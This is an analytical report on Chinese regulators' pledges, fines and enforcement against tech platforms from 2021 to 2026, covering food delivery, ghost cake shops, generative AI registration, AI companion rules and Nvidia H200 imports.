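Other promises named a specific practice. Meituan wrote that it "won't force merchants to 'pick one of two' through unreasonable means", although the last three words left it room to argue that its means were reasonable. JD.com promised never to force such a choice on merchants, according to Global Times' *Baidu, ByteDance and 10 other e-giants sign commitment letters to obey regulations* (2021). This was more than the legal provision SAMR used against Alibaba required of a smaller platform, because that provision binds only dominant companies. Baidu promised to report mergers once they reached the legal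 threshold, which an outsider with the merger's figures could check.

Caixin's *China's Market Regulator Publishes Tech Firms' Vows of Virtue* (2021) reports that ByteDance and Kuaishou, which both run short-video apps with live shopping, pledged to rid their platforms of shoddy goods and unsafe food. Pinduoduo, a discount marketplace, promised to avoid improper pricing.

Nearly all of the specific promises restated duties the companies already had. Baidu, for example, had to report mergers before it promised to do so in its letter. But the letters did show managers which duties officials cared about that month.

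### Meituan, Didi and Ctrip

Four months after the meeting, regulators had fined some of the 34 companies, ordered others to correct their practices and removed apps from app stores, according to *China Comes Down Hard on 34 Internet Platforms for Anti-Competitive Behavior* (Kelsey Cheng, 2021).

In October 2021 SAMR fined Meituan for forcing merchants into exclusive deals, a practice Meituan had pledged in April to stop. The fine does not show that Meituan broke its pledge. SAMR opened the investigation in April, soon after the pledge, and its findings went back to 2018, so most of the conduct it punished came before Meituan signed.

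Didi's case is clearer. If the findings of the CAC, which co-hosted the meeting, are right, Didi was breaking the law when it promised to obey it and kept breaking it for months afterwards.

Ctrip went the longest before being penalized. SAMR fined it, partly for forced exclusivity, in July 2026, five years after it signed the pledge. Ctrip had not changed its conduct, even though by then the Anti-Monopoly Law had banned forced exclusivity for years, Alibaba had paid a record fine for breaching the ban, and Ctrip had promised in writing not to abuse its market position.

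### The subsidy war of 2025

In February 2025 JD.com, until then mainly an online retailer, started delivering restaurant meals and offered large discounts to win customers from Meituan. Alibaba joined in April through its rapid-delivery service, Taobao Flash Sale. Companies at the 2021 meeting had been warned against burning cash to dominate the group-buying market, and three of the signers were now doing something similar in food delivery.

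SAMR summoned JD.com, Meituan and Ele.me in May over competition and the treatment of customers and riders. In July Alibaba announced 50 billion yuan of subsidies over a year. SAMR summoned the companies again on 18 July, and all three groups published pledges on 1 August. MLex's *Amid bitter price wars, China's food-delivery giants commit to fairer competition* (2025) links the pledges to the two summonses.

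The new pledges were more precise than the 2021 letters. *Platforms to rein in aggressive discounting* (Cheng Yu, 2025) reports that Meituan promised not to set prices far below cost, to disclose its subsidy amounts and to let merchants set their own prices. Taobao Flash Sale and Ele.me promised to avoid irrational giveaways such as "0-yuan purchases", orders that cost the customer nothing. JD.com said subsidies "should not be a race to the bottom". It also promised transparent marketing campaigns, according to TechNode's *China's top food delivery platforms pledge to curb unfair subsidies* (2025).

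An analyst quoted in China Daily called the pledges "proactive", but SAMR's spokesperson told reporters in September that the agency had summoned the platforms and secured the pledges (Caixin, *China’s Regulator Ramps Up Push to Curb Food Delivery Subsidy War*, 2025).

The discounts continued in August. Before the pledges, Taobao Flash Sale and Ele.me had reportedly passed 80 million orders a day. In August Alibaba ran a promotion for the "first milk tea of autumn" and reached 120 million in one day. Wang Hanxing's *One Year Into the Food Delivery Price War in China* describes July to September, two months of which came after the pledges, as the war's fiercest quarter. An analyst Wang interviewed estimated that Meituan lost about 2 yuan per order at its worst point that quarter and that its main competitors at one stage lost about 6.

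The companies promised not to sell far below cost, but none of them said how far was too far, so it is hard to judge whether they broke that promise. Meituan could argue that 2 yuan is a small loss on a meal, though a loss of 6 yuan is harder to defend. The promise about free orders is easier to test, but only with a record of the offers customers saw.

Wang Hanxing, relying partly on unnamed insiders, estimates that Alibaba spent about 70 billion yuan on the war in the last nine months of 2025, Meituan 40 billion and JD.com 35 billion, for a total of about 145 billion. Published accounts support the scale of these figures. Meituan's selling expenses exceeded 30 billion yuan in each of the last two quarters of the year, and JD.com's new business division lost 46.6 billion over the whole year.

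Subsidies began to fall in late September. In the first quarter of 2026 the three companies together spent a little over 10 billion yuan, compared with an average of about 48 billion a quarter in 2025. Daily orders fell from a peak of more than 200 million to about 124 million.

The pledges may deserve some credit for this, but the companies also had a financial reason to stop. Meituan's profit from local services fell by 75.6% in the second quarter, before it made any pledge, and net profit fell by more than half at all three groups in the third quarter. Wang Puzhong, who runs Meituan's local services business, had earlier predicted that the war would end in one of three ways: one side would lose, all sides would tire, or a higher authority would force a truce. The companies' accounts are at least as consistent with exhaustion as with a forced truce.

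State pressure grew while the subsidies shrank. In January 2026 the office of the State Council's antitrust committee opened an investigation into the whole food delivery sector, according to Caixin's *Beijing Tightens Scrutiny of Food Delivery Giants Amid Price Wars* (2026). On 23 March regulators in Beijing summoned twelve platforms, including Meituan, JD.com and Taobao Flash Sale. On 26 March SAMR reposted a commentary from the state-run Economic Daily titled "The Food Delivery Battle Should End". The commentary contained no order, yet GMT Eight's *Food Delivery War Nears Its End?* (2026) reports that Meituan's shares rose 13.92% that day, JD.com's 4.85% and Alibaba's 4.63%.

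Investors clearly expected the companies to take the article seriously. But most of the fall in subsidies happened before the article appeared, so it cannot have caused that part, though it may have discouraged a new round of subsidies. Meituan later told investors that its restaurant deliveries had made money on each order in April and May.

The state newspaper Economic Information Daily reported in July 2026 that, after the investigation, SAMR had published ten draft rules on delivery subsidies for comment. The 2019 industry pledge on recommendation algorithms also came before binding provisions, so the August 2025 pledges may turn out to predict the rules better than they predicted the companies' conduct that autumn.

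In June 2026 Beijing's market regulator summoned five shopping platforms, all owned by signers of the 2021 pledges. JD.com had promised transparency, but Global Times' *Major e-commerce platforms in China summoned by market regulator* (2026) reports that it had not disclosed how much it was spending on a subsidy campaign or how it split the cost with merchants. The regulator also faulted Taobao and Pinduoduo over the "10 billion yuan" subsidies they advertised. Taobao refused to say how much it had actually paid, and Pinduoduo could not produce any documents.

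### Ghost cake shops and the inspectors at Pinduoduo

In July 2025, the month of the second summons, a customer in Beijing complained that a birthday cake had arrived with fresh flowers stuck into it. The shop claimed 378 branches. According to Xinhua's *A Cake Order That Led to a Massive Fine* (2026), which SAMR carried on its website, inspectors from Haidian district went to more than twenty of the shop's Beijing addresses, found no shop at any of them and established that the licence numbers were fake. SAMR took over the case in August and brought in more than 200 officers from around the country.

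The officers ordered cakes themselves and traced the orders. A "ghost" shop took the customer's money and then auctioned the order on an app called Zhuandanbao, where the real baker with the lowest bid won. In one case a customer paid 252 yuan and the winning baker bid 80. Liu reports in *How a crummy cake kicked off a food-delivery crisis in China* that the ghost shop kept nearly half the price and the delivery platform took a fifth. SAMR counted 67,604 such shops and more than 3.6 million orders.

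On 17 April 2026 SAMR fined seven platforms a total of 3.597 billion yuan for failing to check the shops' licences. The platforms belong to five companies, all of which had signed the 2021 pledge. According to *‘Ghost Shops’ Land Pinduoduo, Other Chinese E-Commerce Giants With Over USD500 Million* (Zhang Yushuo, 2026), Pinduoduo paid 1.5 billion yuan, Meituan 746 million, JD.com 635 million and Alibaba's Taobao Flash Sale, the former Ele.me, 558 million. Taobao, Tmall and ByteDance's Douyin paid about 140 million between them. SAMR found that each platform had signed a cooperation deal with order-transfer services although it knew, or should have known, that passing on the orders was illegal. ByteDance had promised in 2021 to remove unsafe food from its video platforms.

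SAMR said it penalized Pinduoduo heavily because of the shops themselves and because the company had repeatedly refused to hand over information, submitted false materials and at times resisted inspectors with violence. Xinhua reported that staff shut a door on an official, fracturing a finger and bruising an ankle. Sixth Tone's *China Hits Top Platforms With Record Fine Over Fake Cake Orders* adds that during questioning a Pinduoduo employee held up a sheet of paper telling a colleague to stay silent, then ate it when officials noticed.

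These details come from state media, which had an interest in making the company look bad, but other evidence supports the main point. Three months before the fine, Bloomberg's *China Deepens PDD Probe After Fistfights With Regulators* (2026) cited unnamed people who said that employees had fought with SAMR inspectors in December and that more than 100 investigators, including tax officials, had since gone to the Shanghai headquarters. Pinduoduo did not contest the decision, and said in a statement that it "sincerely accepts and will resolutely comply" (quoted in Ellichipuram, *China fines e‑commerce platforms for food delivery violations*, 2026). In July 2026, Turkey's competition authority, which has no part in Chinese politics, fined Temu for obstructing an on-site inspection (Caixin, 2026).

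Pinduoduo's resistance seems to have increased its fine. Caixin's summary of its article *Sweeping Probe Exposes China's 'Ghost Takeout' Scam* (2026) attributes 9,463 of the unverified shops to Pinduoduo. That would be 14% of the total, yet the company paid 42% of the fines. The comparison is rough because the summary is machine-written and the platforms' counts may overlap. The fine was still small for Pinduoduo, which earned 27.2 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, the fine equaled about five days' profit.

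Other platforms obstructed the investigation less openly. Officials told reporters that some had given system upgrades or a lack of local backups as excuses, and that some had encrypted data to hide violations. A SAMR researcher said that getting access to the platforms' data was the hardest part of the investigation.

After the fine, Pinduoduo's owner, PDD, invested in Xiongan, a new city south of Beijing that the central government promotes. Chen (2026) reports in *Temu owner PDD embraces China’s ‘city of the future’ after regulatory debacle* that PDD registered a company there with 500 million yuan of capital, bought an office building and announced 5,000 jobs. The investment may have pleased officials, but it doesn't affect whether the platform checks food licences.

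Breaches on other matters continued to surface. In September 2026 a district regulator in Shanghai fined Pinduoduo 540,000 yuan over 190 illegal advertisements, including one for a product that would supposedly make the buyer five centimetres taller in a month. The law sets such fines at three to five times the advertising fees, but Pinduoduo kept no separate record of those fees (Ding 2026), so the regulator had to use a fixed range of up to 1 million yuan.

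### Promises and conduct compared

| Company | Promise | Later conduct | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 2021: no exclusive deals | SAMR declared its rectification complete in 2024 | SAMR's own supervision |
| Meituan | 2021: no forcing merchants to "pick one of two" | SAMR fined it for this in October 2021, mostly for conduct before the pledge | SAMR investigation |
| Didi | 2021: to obey the law | Went on collecting data illegally, by the CAC's account | CAC review after the New York listing |
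| Ctrip | 2021: "not abuse market dominance" | SAMR fined it in July 2026 for abuses that included forced exclusivity | Local summonses, then a SAMR investigation |
| ByteDance | 2021: no unsafe food on its video platforms | Douyin hosted unlicensed cake shops | A customer's complaint about another shop's cake |
| Pinduoduo | 2021: no improper pricing; to obey the law | Hosted unlicensed cake shops, obstructed inspectors, ran illegal advertisements | The same complaint; SAMR's monitoring of advertisements |
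| Alibaba, Meituan, JD.com | 2025: restraint on subsidies, including no prices far below cost | Lost money on delivery orders in the following months | Company accounts, analysts and unnamed insiders |
| JD.com | 2025: transparent marketing | Did not disclose subsidy amounts in a 2026 campaign | Beijing regulator's checks before a shopping festival |

Only Alibaba's promise on exclusive deals has a good outcome in the table. Regulators issued a formal decision against Alibaba and then supervised it for years. They did the same with Meituan, which SAMR ordered in October 2021 to report on its compliance for three years. The table doesn't show that signing made companies behave worse or that nearly all the signers broke their promises.

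One difficulty is the lack of a control group, because SAMR summoned almost every large consumer platform in China in 2021. All the companies it fined in April 2026 had signed the pledge, but so had nearly all the companies it could have fined. Huolala, a freight platform outside the 34, also came under SAMR's antitrust supervision, which suggests that companies off the list could still face scrutiny, but one company is too few for a comparison.

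Comparing the same companies before and after April 2021 also does little to isolate the effect of the pledges. They came in the same week as a threat of severe punishment and the largest antitrust fine in China's history, imposed on Alibaba. If Meituan stopped forcing merchants to choose between platforms that spring, Alibaba's fine is at least as likely a cause as Meituan's pledge.

The record also consists almost entirely of breaches that someone detected. Regulators later penalised or summoned at least ten of the 34 signers: Alibaba, Ele.me, Meituan, JD.com, Pinduoduo, ByteDance, Didi, Ctrip, Qunar and Xiaohongshu. These include most of the biggest platforms, which regulators watch most closely. The other 24 may have kept their promises, or nobody may have checked. The cake case shows that a lack of recorded breaches can be weak evidence of compliance. An investigation that began because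 one customer disliked the flowers found that thousands of shops with fake licences had sold millions of cakes on the country's best-known platforms.

Given these limits, the evidence suggests that knowing a company had signed in 2021 would not have helped anyone predict its conduct, because every likely offender had signed the same kind of letter. The practices that officials listed at the meeting were a fairly good guide to what the state would punish over the next five years. Regulators later punished forced exclusivity at Meituan and Ctrip and privacy violations at Didi, and they investigated cash-burning in food delivery.

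### Supervised orders and open pledges

Orders about specific conduct, with an official checking the result, appear to have worked better. Alibaba's exclusive deals are one example, and Huolala is a better documented one because SAMR published figures. Under SAMR's supervision, Huolala stopped using algorithms to push down freight prices and dropped its rules on exclusive vehicle stickers. Its average commission fell from about 11% to about 9%, which SAMR says saves drivers more than 1.3 billion yuan a year. Drivers can check the commission against their own receipts.

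In its April 2026 decisions on cake shops, SAMR also ordered the platforms to remove the ghost shops, end their deals with order-transfer services and accept no new cake shops for three to nine months. The platforms removed the shops and ended the deals, according to Zhang Yushuo. Within days, Sixth Tone reporters found that they could no longer download the Zhuandanbao app, a check that required no access to company data.

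One counterexample is Zhengzhou's order to Ctrip, which had no large fine behind it and did not work. Alibaba had already paid 18 billion yuan when its supervision began, so the fine may explain most of the company's compliance. SAMR also chooses which rectifications to announce and has little reason to publicise failures.

Even so, regulators continue to collect pledges. In May 2026 the CAC reported the first results of a campaign on recommendation algorithms at 14 platforms, including Meituan, JD.com, Didi and Trip.com. According to TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026), the companies had carried out 63 changes and made 139 new commitments. Outsiders can learn something from the changes if the CAC or the companies describe them in enough detail to check. The new commitments have the same weakness as the 2021 letters unless someone later inspects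 the algorithms.

Alibaba's record suggests that a supervised order can have a narrow effect. The company satisfied SAMR on exclusive deals, which the penalty decision had described in detail and which merchants could see. In the guidance letter, SAMR had also advised Alibaba, in general terms, to maintain fair competition, but in 2025, the year after the supervision ended, Alibaba spent more than either rival on a subsidy war that SAMR had twice asked the industry to stop.

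## Licensing of generative AI services since 2023

Since August 2023, developers of public chatbots have had to assess the safety of their models and register them with the CAC, which can delay a launch until it is satisfied. They therefore deal with the regulator before they have any users, whereas Ant, Didi and the 34 platforms had already grown large when regulators confronted them.

Informal pressure came before these rules. By February 2023 Chinese authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, according to a Nikkei Asia report that Angela Zhang cites in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. The CAC published draft rules in April, and the final ones followed in July. Around the start of August, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store on official orders.

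### The Interim Measures and their first draft

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values", prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and keep minors from becoming addicted to their services. If they find illegal content, they must stop it, retrain the model and tell the authorities. Officials can require providers to explain their training data and algorithms.

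Article 17 also requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. In practice, this covers any chatbot or image generator open to the public. The 2022 rules set the filing deadline at ten working days after a service starts, so under these two texts alone, a company could launch first and file afterwards.

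The April 2023 draft was stricter than the final text. It required developers to ensure that their training data were true, accurate, objective and diverse, whereas the final text requires them to "employ effective measures" to improve the data in those respects. Under the draft, a company that trains on billions of web pages could have been in breach because of one false page. Under the final text it only has to show that it made a reasonable effort, and outsiders have no measure of what is reasonable.

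Regulators made other concessions. The draft covered both the development and the use of public AI products, but the final version dropped development, according to the law firm Han Kun (2023). The CAC also deleted the draft's own fines and the power to end a service permanently (PwC China, 2023). Regulators can still fine providers under the data and cybersecurity laws. Where those laws have no relevant provision, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service.

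### The 31 risks

A national standard supplies the numbers that the Measures lack. The cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a first version in February 2024. The final version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, not mandatory, but a company that ignored it would have a hard time registering. Its introduction states that it supports registration, and Wang, Zhao and Cao (2025) explain in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* that authorities refer to such standards when they interpret and enforce the rules.

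The standard lists 31 risks in five groups and sets minimum sizes for the tools that developers use to catch them.

| Group | Risks | Blocked keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of "socialist core values", from subversion to pornography | 8 | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | no minimum | 20 |
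| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | no minimum | 20 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | no minimum | 20 |

A developer needs at least 10,000 keywords in total, updated weekly, and 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. At least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of the 31 listed risks.

The rule on training data applies to each source separately. A developer samples a website or dataset before collecting it, and may not use any of it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After collection, the developer samples it again and applies the same limit.

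The developer also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". This makes it harder to pass by training the model to refuse anything that sounds political.

Several companies that must pass the test helped write the standard, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax, alongside universities and state institutes. An early draft required a blacklist of data sources, but later drafts dropped this requirement. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

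### How a company registers a chatbot

The best account of registration in practice is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process, and some of what they said was contradictory.

A company first submits its name, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment to the algorithm registry that the 2022 rules created. This step is largely a formality. If the product is a public chatbot, the company then goes through a second procedure, which lawyers call large-model registration. Article 17 does not mention this procedure. One lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later".

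A developer applying for a licence needs a safety self-assessment, a user agreement, data-labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The state has published technical guidelines for preparing these, and the developer can run the tests they specify in-house.

The next stage is mostly unpublished. The company creates accounts for the provincial office of the CAC, and officials use them to question the model before launch. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced this work to other organisations. If the testers do not like the answers, the company adjusts the model and the testers try again, sometimes for several rounds. There is no official list of what they test, though everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that content comes first.

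Companies also learn in these talks whether the second procedure covers them, since officials have sometimes applied it to products meant only for business customers. The lawyers disagreed on whether a company applies or waits for the CAC to ask, and on whether provincial offices run their own tests or only forward the file. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy that sells help with filing, tells clients that talks before the formal application add one to three months. Contact with the CAC seems to continue after launch.

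Services built on a model that has already passed have a simpler route.

Scholars disagree about what to call this system. Matt Sheehan describes it as close to licensing, because regulators withheld registration until they were satisfied with a model. Angela Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many firms merely file their assessments with local CAC offices, though Zhang also calls the assessment a licensing requirement in the same article. Both descriptions can be right about different products, but for a new public chatbot, Bit Wise's account clearly supports Sheehan's.

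The CAC publishes a list of the services whose filings succeed. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* shows 190 by August 2024 and 302 by the end of that year, when another 105 applications had registered by the simpler route. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reports 346 by the end of March 2025, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot.

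Nobody publishes a list of the models that fail to register, and no failure is final because a company can keep trying. The news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models in May 2024, of which about 45% had registered. But academic institutions had built 60 of them and may never have wanted to launch them. So outsiders can't work out how often officials hold a model back, or for how long.

The licensing process applies informal pressure through a written procedure. The regulator's demands are private and change from month to month, as they do in window guidance. But unlike Didi, which took the risk of listing in New York without officials' agreement, an AI company cannot launch its product until officials agree.

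### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Some developers skipped registration. The CAC targeted them in "Rectification of AI Technology Misuse", a campaign it launched on 30 April 2025 as part of its "Qinglang" ("Clear and Bright") series. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) describes three months of enforcement in two phases. Unregistered AI products were a main target of the first phase, and the second dealt with disinformation, including networks of automated accounts and mass-produced posts. The CAC also pursued people who used AI to impersonate a victim's friends and relatives in scams, or to "resurrect" the dead without consent.

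By the end of the first phase in June, authorities had taken down more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of content, and closed or penalised more than 3,700 accounts. Local offices carried out much of this enforcement. The Shanghai CAC penalised three applications that had launched without completing the required process, and the Zhejiang CAC told app stores to remove a face-swapping app that had not undergone a security assessment. Li also reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that some Shanghai services had to suspend operations after generating pornographic and violent content, and that Beijing regulators shut nearly 100 accounts.

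These counts of punishments do not show what share of offenders the campaign reached. The 3,500 products were about ten times the number of services that had registered by that spring, so most of them probably came from small operators rather than frontier labs. For a lab that had already registered, the campaign mainly confirmed that registration was worth the trouble.

The CAC launched the 2026 campaign at the end of April with the Ministry of Public Security and other agencies, again for several months. Reuters reported that the campaign targeted AI-enabled fraud, deepfakes, disinformation, and illegal applications that violate privacy or intellectual property. The Next Web also expected action against unregistered models and infringing training data, but inferred this from the earlier campaign and the new rules, not from an official list. Officials had more written grounds for penalties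 than in the 2025 campaign, because labels on AI-generated content became mandatory in September 2025. Penalties could include orders to fix a problem by a deadline, suspension and, in serious cases, referral to the police.

### Rules for AI companions

On 27 December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for "anthropomorphic" AI, meaning services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. Chinese regulators had followed a US lawsuit over a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.ai. They had also long limited minors' time on video games.

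Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reported that the draft caused heated debate among Chinese developers. The draft defined the services it covered broadly enough to include nearly every chatbot, since most can sound sympathetic when a user is upset. It also barred providers from training models on users' conversations without each user's separate consent. Existing standards let companies use this data by default if users could opt out within four clicks.

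*China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, February 2026) called the consent rule "a prime candidate for being softened or removed entirely". The CAC and four other agencies issued the final rules for AI companion services on 10 April, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through them article by article.

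| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Any that interact emotionally with users | Only *ongoing* emotional interaction; work assistants, customer service and study tools excluded |
| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent from each user | Separate consent for sensitive personal information only |
| A user who mentions suicide | A human must take over the conversation | The provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
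| Minors | Companionship allowed with a guardian's permission | Virtual partners and relatives prohibited; other companion services need a guardian's consent under 14 |
| "Core socialist values" in training data | Required | Required |

The CAC made concessions on the requirements that would have burdened companies the most, but it became stricter about minors and did not change its position on political content.

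Providers must file a safety assessment before launching a companion service, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They must remind users every two hours how long they have been talking. Under the written rules, officials may also summon a company's head after a security incident or where they see significant risks. The highest fine is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000.

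### Why Doubao and Qwen removed their custom agents

ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen are China's two largest consumer AI apps, with about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March 2026. On both apps, people could build their own "agents", chatbots with a fixed personality such as a tutor, a fictional character or a lover, and some users modelled theirs on dead relatives.

Tencent removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao app on 30 June. On 3 July Doubao announced that its agents would go offline on 15 July, the day the rules took effect, and Qwen followed a day later. TechNode reported that users could view their old settings and chats until 15 October, after which the data would be unrecoverable. Maynard explains in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots* that the Chinese word for these characters also means software agents in general, so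 English headlines made the removals sound broader than they were.

The rules did not require any of this. Adults in China may still use an AI companion, even a romantic one, if the provider completes the assessment and builds in the safeguards. Users complained that the companies could have checked ages or charged for access. ByteDance sent its users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, where they could keep creating characters.

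State media and Caixin Global (2026) attributed the removals to compliance, and three competitors are unlikely to have dropped the same feature within about two weeks for unrelated product reasons. Doubao's notice cited "product function adjustments", according to The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China's new rules bite* (2026). That explanation is partly right, because taking the characters out kept ByteDance's main app closer to the work and study tools that the rules exclude, and confined the regulated business to a smaller app. Analysts quoted by Lv (2026), in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*, expected other firms to do the same.

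The best explanation for the removals is that the companies were more cautious than the written rules required. The rules left "ongoing emotional interaction" undefined, and the technical standard that was supposed to define it had not appeared by July. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on the standards committee, had proposed that a conversation count as emotional if it met two of three criteria: the system was detecting the user's emotions, the results affected its answers, and it spoke in a "structured empathetic style". Even that test would be hard to apply to characters that users had written themselves. Dong and Wang (2026), in a Chinese university journal, found the final rules unclear about both key concepts and whom they regulate. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) reports that Alibaba took its features down until it could work out how to comply.

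Both companies would have worried about suspension rather than the small fines. The rules let officials stop a service from registering new users, and Didi's experience had shown how long that could last.

The companies seem to have been protecting their flagship apps more than their users. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* found that Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated the day the rules took effect, said only that the app "may" verify a user's age. Its minor mode was optional unless users identified themselves as underage. Smaller companion apps kept running.

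Outsiders could see the features disappear and read the notices, but the motives are less certain. Press accounts point to the deadline and the missing standard and do not mention a private instruction, though there may have been one.

### Do companies push back?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that foreigners underestimate how often Chinese companies resist the state. In ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, he writes that for a compliance manager at a Chinese company "pushing back against the government is just part of the job". Alibaba and Tencent, for example, refused to give customers' loan data to a national credit-scoring scheme. Ding also cites the softened data rule of 2023 and the abandoned blacklist. Ding presents a commentary by Chen He, a data compliance manager at a securities firm, who predicted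 that AI companies would collectively object to the companion rules and that the final version would be very different.

Chen was right, and the consent rule changed much as Singer and Sheehan had expected. But the softer final text does not prove that companies forced the change, because the state had its own reasons to relax the rules in 2023. Besides the weak economy, Angela Zhang points to American limits on chip exports, which had made regulators less willing to burden the industry. Zhang reads the final Interim Measures as a signal to companies that the government wanted them to grow, and officials who wanted AI to succeed may have been easy to persuade.

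The draft companion rules also required training data to reflect core socialist values. Ding predicted that the CAC would weaken this requirement because it would be so hard to enforce, but the CAC kept it. Chinese companies seem able to bargain over the cost of compliance, but there is little sign that they can bargain over political content.

Control over political content has been tight throughout. In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) describes how developers must keep politically sensitive material out of training and filter their models' output. Tests by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found that leading Chinese models refused or evaded questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi Jinping, or repeated the official line. The effect can remain after other developers retrain a model. A chatbot in Uganda built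 by retraining Alibaba's Qwen-3 repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government.

These tests are better evidence of conduct than anything the companies or the CAC have announced, because anyone with access to a model can repeat them.

### What labs work on, and what they can skip

To stay registered, a lab must update its keyword lists every week and its test questions every month, and employ enough staff to monitor its services at their current size. It must label AI-generated content with both visible marks and hidden technical ones. The labelling rule and the national standard that explains it both took effect on 1 September 2025, so companies did not have to guess at the details as they did with the rules on AI companions. If children can use the product, the lab must let guardians limit how long they use it, and under the companion rules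 it also needs a separate mode for minors.

A model can pass the assessment without being tested for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to carry out a major cyberattack, helping to build a biological weapon or escaping human control. A chatbot that explained how to make a poison could still fail for endangering people's health, and the standard tells developers to look for hidden backdoors in their models. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the current rules mainly address harmful content and security, and they recommend that regulators make evaluations of catastrophic risk compulsory. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework lists weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as risks, but it is not binding.

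The Interim Measures also exclude any model that a company does not offer to the public. A lab could train a model far more capable than its chatbot, use it only for its own research, and never have to register it.

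## Pressure over Nvidia chips and overseas access to Chinese models

A lab that keeps a model for its own research can stay off the CAC's register, but it still needs chips to train it. Nvidia, an American company, makes the chips that most labs want, so Washington and Beijing can each cut off the supply. Labs also want foreign customers, and in 2026 Chinese officials began to ask how much of the labs' technology should go abroad. Decisions about chips and exports affect a lab more than content filters do, because they help determine how good its models can get and who can use them.

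### Permission to buy Nvidia's H200

Until the summer of 2026, Beijing blocked imports of the H200, an Nvidia processor for training and running AI models. In early July, The Information, an American technology news site, reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), companies had to apply, stating how many chips they wanted and why. Officials were still deciding the total, which might stay below 200,000.

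*China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) put that total at less than half of what the companies had requested. If the figure is right, official pressure had changed what the companies bought without changing their demand.

Beijing wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and worried about the security of American hardware, but it also had reason to give way because its labs were short of computing power. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said officials meant to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" and still aimed for self-sufficiency.

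On 9 July, *What China's rumored limited reopening to Nvidia's H200 implies* (Hsiao, 2026) still described the plan as rumoured and tentative. Six weeks later, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the chips. *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026) credits the news of the permission to the Financial Times. The permission is credible because the Financial Times reported it and Reuters reported the deliveries. Its terms are less certain, because outsiders know them only from the press.

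*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licences are understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, so only about a tenth of that allowance had crossed the border. Most of the rest must stay outside the mainland, and Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that these chips must stay in Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them.

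The companies applied for import licences and waited for a decision. Officials grant the licences case by case, so a company cannot predict from a rule how many chips it will get. It also cannot easily ignore the decision, because thousands of processors have to pass through customs.

Chinese labs could still use Nvidia chips in other countries. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that Nvidia had told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue from customers outside China. Nvidia is unlikely to have set this limit unless some providers were earning most of their revenue from Chinese customers.

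This got around the import block, but it probably did not defy Beijing. Beijing's condition that most licensed H200s stay outside the mainland only makes sense if companies may use them there. Its October proposal on AI exports would also make things easier for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad.

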